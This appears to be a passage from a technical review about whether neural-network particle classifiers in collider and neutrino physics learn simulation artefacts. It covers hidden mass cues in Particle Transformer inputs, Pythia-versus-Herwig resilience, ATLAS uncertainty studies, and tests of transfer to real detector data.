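The clearest hidden cue so far is in the inputs to the Particle Transformer that Neeraj and Sarkar studied. Its builders call this version "kinematics-only" because it receives the particles' energies, momenta and directions but no particle-type labels. However, a particle's mass can be calculated from its energy and momentum, using the same formula as for jet mass.

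The simulated jets keep the mass that the generator assigned to each particle. Charged hadrons have the mass of a pion (82% of them), a kaon (12%) or a proton (6%), muons have their own mass, and electrons, photons and neutral hadrons have practically none. The network receives the logarithms of energy $E$ and transverse momentum $p_T$, whose difference is

$$\ln E-\ln p_T=\frac12\ln\left(\cosh^2\eta+\frac{m^2}{p_T^2}\right),$$

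where $\eta$ is the pseudorapidity. Particles in a narrow jet have nearly the same $\eta$, and the network also receives each particle's small offset from the jet's axis. By comparing particles within a jet, it can therefore isolate the term $m^2/p_T^2$. It also receives the combined mass of every pair of particles, which contains the same information.

Each particle in the table has only very slightly more energy than a massless one with the same momentum. The differences listed are for particles moving at right angles to the beam.

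| Particle | Mass (GeV) | Extra energy at 2 GeV | Extra energy at 20 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.106 | 0.14% | 0.0014% |
| Pion | 0.140 | 0.24% | 0.0024% |
| Kaon | 0.494 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| Proton | 0.938 | 10.5% | 0.11% |

Neeraj and Sarkar found signs that the network responds to these differences. They examined the latents whose activity best matched muon identity. Muons are often energetic and isolated, so they checked whether these latents simply detect those properties. They reweighted the other particle types to match the muons in momentum rank and isolation, and called a latent muon-specific if it was still active at least three times as often on muons as on every other type. In the middle of the network, 51 of the 64 latents examined met this threshold, as did 94 of 112 in the last particle layer. No individual latent had passed all their null controls, so the evidence comes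 from the latents as a group.

They then changed the masses and recalculated the energies, leaving every momentum as it was. The original accuracy was 0.746.

| Change to the inputs | Loss of accuracy | Type of jet with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| All particles massless | 0.106 | Higgs to gluons |
| Only muons massless | 0.016 | Higgs to bottom quarks |
| Kaons and protons given the pion mass | 0.022 | Higgs to bottom quarks |
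| Masses shuffled among the particles in each jet | 0.115 | Higgs to a lepton, a neutrino and two quarks |

The second and third losses make physical sense, because particles containing bottom quarks often decay to muons and kaons. Neeraj and Sarkar had expected removing the muon mass to most affect jets with an energetic electron or muon from a top or Higgs decay, but these jets were affected less, probably because their muons are easy to recognise without it.

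Those two changes account for only 0.038 of the 0.106. Much of the rest may come from pions. Making them massless removes the mass difference between most charged hadrons and the neutral particles, so the network may have been using mass to tell which particles are charged. The separate losses needn't add up to the total, though, and Neeraj and Sarkar caution that all the altered jets lie outside the training distribution. The drops measure how much this network depends on the masses, and a network trained without them might lose much less.

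The version of the network that also receives particle identities has the same architecture and trained on the same jets, but making every particle massless lowered its performance by only 0.018. If unfamiliar inputs alone had caused the damage to the version without identities, this version's performance should have dropped more. The small drop is what one would expect if the network used the explicit labels instead of the mass cue.

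A collider detector doesn't supply this information in the same form, although the masses and the link between muons and bottom quarks are real physics. Telling a 2 GeV muon from a pion by mass requires measuring energy and momentum to about 0.1%, and calorimeters measure energies in this range to a few percent at best. Detectors identify muons mainly because muons pass through the calorimeters and reach chambers outside. Reconstruction software then typically assigns the muon mass to those particles and the pion mass to all charged hadrons. Some of the muon information would survive in real data, with identification errors, but most of the kaon and proton information would not. A probe for "muon identity" would find the same concept in simulated or real data, so researchers also have to ask how the information entered the input.

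### Comparing Pythia and Herwig

Physicists raised the general worry soon after they began to use deep networks on jets. Barnard, Dawe and colleagues (2016), in *Parton Shower Uncertainties in Jet Substructure Analyses with Deep Neural Networks*, tested classifiers of W jets on images from the simulators Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa. When the classifiers kept the same share of W jets, their rejection of ordinary jets differed by up to 50% between simulators, although all three simulators described the collider data of the time adequately. Barnard and colleagues were particularly concerned that the networks relied on low-energy particles, which the simulators model instead of calculating from first principles.

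Later work supports that concern. According to *Taming modeling uncertainties with Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging* (2022), Pythia and Herwig produce different jet structure mainly because they model hadronisation differently, while their different treatments of the earlier branching of quarks and gluons matter little. Real jets can also differ from both programs' predictions. *Unbinned Deep Learning Jet Substructure Measurement in High $Q^2$ ep collisions* (2023) reports that, in electron–proton collisions at the HERA collider, Herwig predicted too many charged particles per jet and Pythia too few. The number of particles is the most important quantity for telling quark jets from gluon jets, so a network trained on either program's jets would learn from a somewhat wrong distribution.

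Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, measured how accuracy trades off against dependence on the simulator. They trained many classifiers on jets simulated with Pythia and defined resilience by the percentage difference between a classifier's AUC on Pythia jets and on Herwig jets. A classifier is on the Pareto frontier if no other is better in both AUC and resilience. Large networks such as the Particle Transformer had the highest AUCs but were less resilient than energy flow networks and simple shape observables. Training small networks to imitate a large one improved many of them, but none surpassed the frontier.

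*Looking inside jets* (2019) describes the same trade-off for quark–gluon classifiers built from single observables, so it isn't specific to neural networks. Resilience also doesn't depend only on infrared and collinear safety. Particle counts are not infrared and collinear safe, yet in the 2025 comparison they gave a better combination of AUC and resilience for quark and gluon jets than energy flow networks alone.

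Gambhir and colleagues also examined what low resilience does to a measurement. They estimated the fraction $\kappa$ of quark jets in a mixed sample by maximising

$$\sum_i \ln\big[\kappa\,\ell(x_i)+1-\kappa\big],$$

where $\ell(x_i)$ is the network's estimate of the quark–gluon likelihood ratio for jet $i$. The estimate depends on the size of the ratio as well as on the ranking of jets, so a network with a good AUC can still give a wrong fraction. They compared a large and a small network of the same type, both trained on Pythia, and repeated the experiment with ten retrained copies. To calibrate the results, they used additional classifiers that separate Pythia jets from Herwig jets and reweighted one sample to resemble the other.

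| Network | True quark fraction | Estimate on Pythia jets | Estimate on Herwig jets | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.50 | 0.490 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.007 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.253 ± 0.005 | 0.125 ± 0.005 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.50 | 0.504 ± 0.013 | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.258 ± 0.013 | 0.157 ± 0.014 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

Gambhir and colleagues conclude that the large network stays biased after calibration and the small one doesn't. The evidence for this difference is weaker at a true fraction of 0.50, where the calibrated estimates are off by similar amounts, 0.029 for the large network and 0.022 for the small one. The small network counts as unbiased there mainly because its uncertainty is nearly three times as large. The difference is clearer at 0.25, where the errors are 0.055 and 0.018. Both networks were badly wrong before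 calibration, so the small one was resilient only compared with the large one.

Comparing simulators can show that a result depends on one of them, but it can't establish that the result holds in nature. Pythia and Herwig share much of their theory, and their developers adjust both to measured data. A network could rely on an error common to both and still perform equally well on each.

### Systematic uncertainties at ATLAS

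Physicists express the mismatch between simulation and data as a scale factor, the ratio of a classifier's efficiency in simulation to its efficiency in data. If a classifier keeps 50% of top jets in simulation and 45% in data, the factor is about 1.11, and its uncertainty contributes to the uncertainty of every result that uses the classifier. Measuring the factor requires real collisions and a separate study for each classifier, so physicists have measured it for only a few of the networks that use individual particles.

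The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, used a quicker method in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024). It compared five networks that receive the particles in a jet with one that receives 15 standard observables. It altered the simulated jets to represent known uncertainties and measured how much each classifier's efficiency changed. To isolate the effect of hadronisation for ordinary jets, it ran Sherpa once with the cluster model and once with the string model. To isolate the effect of the earlier branching, it ran Herwig with two branching models.

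The best-performing classifiers had the largest uncertainties. The ATLAS researchers warn that their method is approximate and unsuitable for an actual measurement, though adequate for comparing classifiers. According to a summary by Gambhir and colleagues, the ATLAS classifiers were more sensitive to uncertainties in the physics model than to those in the detector. These results are consistent with the idea that the extra accuracy comes partly from details that simulators get wrong, but they don't prove it. A classifier that uses more of the real information in a jet also has more possible sources of error, even if each piece of information is genuine. The simulation that ATLAS used also described the number of particles per jet well in real collisions rich in top quarks, so a feature that varies between simulators isn't necessarily wrong in the one an experiment uses.

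A scale factor corrects the number of jets a classifier accepts, so a measurement can be right even if the classifier depends on an artefact. It doesn't show whether the network has learned physics, or which feature differs between simulation and data.

### MicroBooNE's scores on real images

Abratenko and colleagues compared the MicroBooNE network's scores on real and simulated images. They had left GENIE out of the training, but they used it to simulate events for this comparison and overlaid those events on real recordings of cosmic rays. Other programs selected the events, so the network did not influence which images entered the samples.

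The first sample consisted of likely interactions with one muon and one proton, 478 from data and 466 from simulation. In both, proton and muon scores were mostly high and electron and photon scores mostly low. Abratenko and colleagues measured the agreement with $\chi^2$, which sums the squared differences between two histograms in units of their uncertainties. With 20 degrees of freedom, values near 20 are typical. They found 9.9 for the muon score, 15.8 for the electron, 22.0 for the photon, 27.0 for the pion and 32.4 for the proton. A single score would reach at least 32.4 by chance about 4% of the time, and at least one of five independent scores would do so about 18% of the time, so the proton result is not a concern.

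The second, larger sample tested showers with 2,051 real and 2,011 simulated images. Its events were selected to find neutral pions, and according to the simulation 60% contained one. Any cosmic rays near the vertex were also left in these images. With 39 degrees of freedom, $\chi^2$ was 43.6 for the electron score, 42.8 for the photon and 24.0 for the muon. The comparisons included uncertainties in the neutrino beam and interaction model, but not yet in the detector response.

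This is evidence of transfer, since a network that relied heavily on an artefact of the simulated detector would probably have scored real images differently. The small samples limit the strength of this evidence. With 478 images in about 20 bins, an average bin holds about 24 images and has a statistical uncertainty of about 20%.

Agreement between scores on simulated and real images also doesn't show how well the network recognises each particle, because nobody knows exactly what the real sample contains. Suppose 60% of simulated images contain a photon and the network recognises 80% of them. Ignoring false alarms, it gives a high photon score to 48% of the simulated images. If the interaction model is wrong and 64% of real images contain a photon, the network could recognise only 75% of them and still give a high photon score to 48% of the real images.

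Agreement between data and simulation also doesn't show which feature the scores depend on. The gap classifier, the trunk classifier and the pixel counter described earlier would each give matching scores in both if the simulation models gap lengths, trunk charge and particle energies correctly. MicroBooNE's masking test suggested that its network uses the trunk, but that test used simulated images, and the comparison with data didn't include masking real images.

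### Particles from a test beam

A test beam can supply particles of known type and energy, which neutrino experiments lack. Rolph and colleagues tested their crystal calorimeter in a beam at CERN in 2025 and applied their boosted decision trees, trained on GEANT4 simulations, to events between 5 and 10 GeV. They used the trees instead of their graph network because the trees identified electrons better, so the test provides no evidence about whether the neural network works on real data.

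The energies recorded in the calorimeter looked right for each label. Events labelled as electrons peaked near the beam energy, particles that crossed without showering formed a sharp peak, and showering hadrons spread over a broad range. This agreement is stronger evidence because the trees never received the total energy. Their inputs describe only the shape of the shower and the relative energies of the crystal bars, which don't change if every energy is multiplied by the same factor. Rolph and colleagues chose such inputs partly because the energy scale may differ slightly between simulation and data.

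However, Rolph and colleagues had removed the upstream detectors that could have identified each particle independently, because these would have spread the beam's momentum. The energy peak suggests that most particles labelled as electrons were electrons, but it doesn't directly give the share of electrons that the trees missed. Rolph and colleagues expected the 5 GeV beam to be fairly pure in electrons and the 6 GeV beam to be contaminated, but their table implies that electrons made up 31% of events at 5 GeV and 84% at 6 GeV. Two columns may have been swapped. If not, either the beams differed from what they expected or the trees mislabelled many particles, and identifying each particle independently would show which.

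### Distorting the simulated detector

FASERCAL is still a proposal, so there are no real events to test the network on. Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues instead raised or lowered all the simulated energy deposits in 3DCAL and the two calorimeters by the same percentage, up to 10%, and ran the trained network on 3,200 events. The AUC stayed between 0.9326 and 0.9331 for interaction type and between 0.889 and 0.893 for charm. The error in the vertex position changed by only about 0.13 mm.

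The stable AUC is weaker evidence than it looks, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a common factor can change the scores without changing their order. In the idealised trunk example, raising every charge by 10% moves the electron and photon averages to 2.2 and 4.4 MeV/cm and widens both distributions by 10%. The AUC is unchanged at 0.998, but a fixed cut at 3 MeV/cm mislabels 7.3% of electrons instead of 2.3%. Error rates at a fixed threshold would be a stricter test of the network.

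If the network estimated visible energy by adding up deposits, its estimates would have changed by about 10% in the scan, but the typical estimate changed by less than 1%. The network may estimate energy mainly from the number and arrangement of lit cells, or the processing of its inputs may remove the overall scale. Either would protect it from a calibration error, but the first would also make its estimates depend on how well the simulation describes the shape of events. Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues say that the scan doesn't cover errors in a single subsystem, missing channels or errors in the neutrino generator.

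Missing channels matter particularly for the photon gap because a dead wire can create a false one. Abratenko, Abrego-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Ionization Charge Identification in the Short-Baseline Neutrino Program Neutrino Detectors*, studied a network that separates signal from noise in two liquid-argon detectors, SBND and ICARUS. They varied the simulated detectors in ways suggested by the behaviour of the real ones, and trained some versions of the network on data with randomly chosen wires removed. With or without this extra training, the network was more robust to the variations than the older threshold method. Researchers could test a particle classifier the same way and check whether removing wires near the vertex raises an electron's photon score.

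### Testing a feature on known particles

To test transfer directly, researchers need real particles whose type they can identify without using the network or the feature being tested. Neutral pions can supply the photons. If two showers have a combined mass close to the pion's 135 MeV, they are probably the two photons from its decay, regardless of the length of their gaps or the charge in their trunks. For electrons, researchers could use a test beam with separate particle-identification detectors.

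Researchers could then group real photons by gap length, plot the network's average raw photon output for each group, and do the same for simulated photons with matching energies and directions. If the network uses the gap in the same way for both, the curves should match. Repeating this with trunk dE/dx would show whether any difference is limited to one feature. To test whether the output depends on the gap, they could also slide the real showers towards the vertex and compare the change in output with the change for simulated showers. These separate comparisons would reveal a mismatch even when the total scores for real and simulated photons agree by accident because one feature has too much influence and another too little.

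Existing experiments could carry out such a test. The gap classifier with its 4 cm cut should mislabel 19.9% of photons if the mean conversion distance is 18 cm, and 23.4% if it is 15 cm. Separating these two rates by three standard errors takes about 1,200 photons. MicroBooNE's second sample probably contains about that many images with neutral pions, but its selection favoured showers close to the vertex, which distorted the distribution of gaps. A usable sample would need a looser selection or a correction for the excluded photons.
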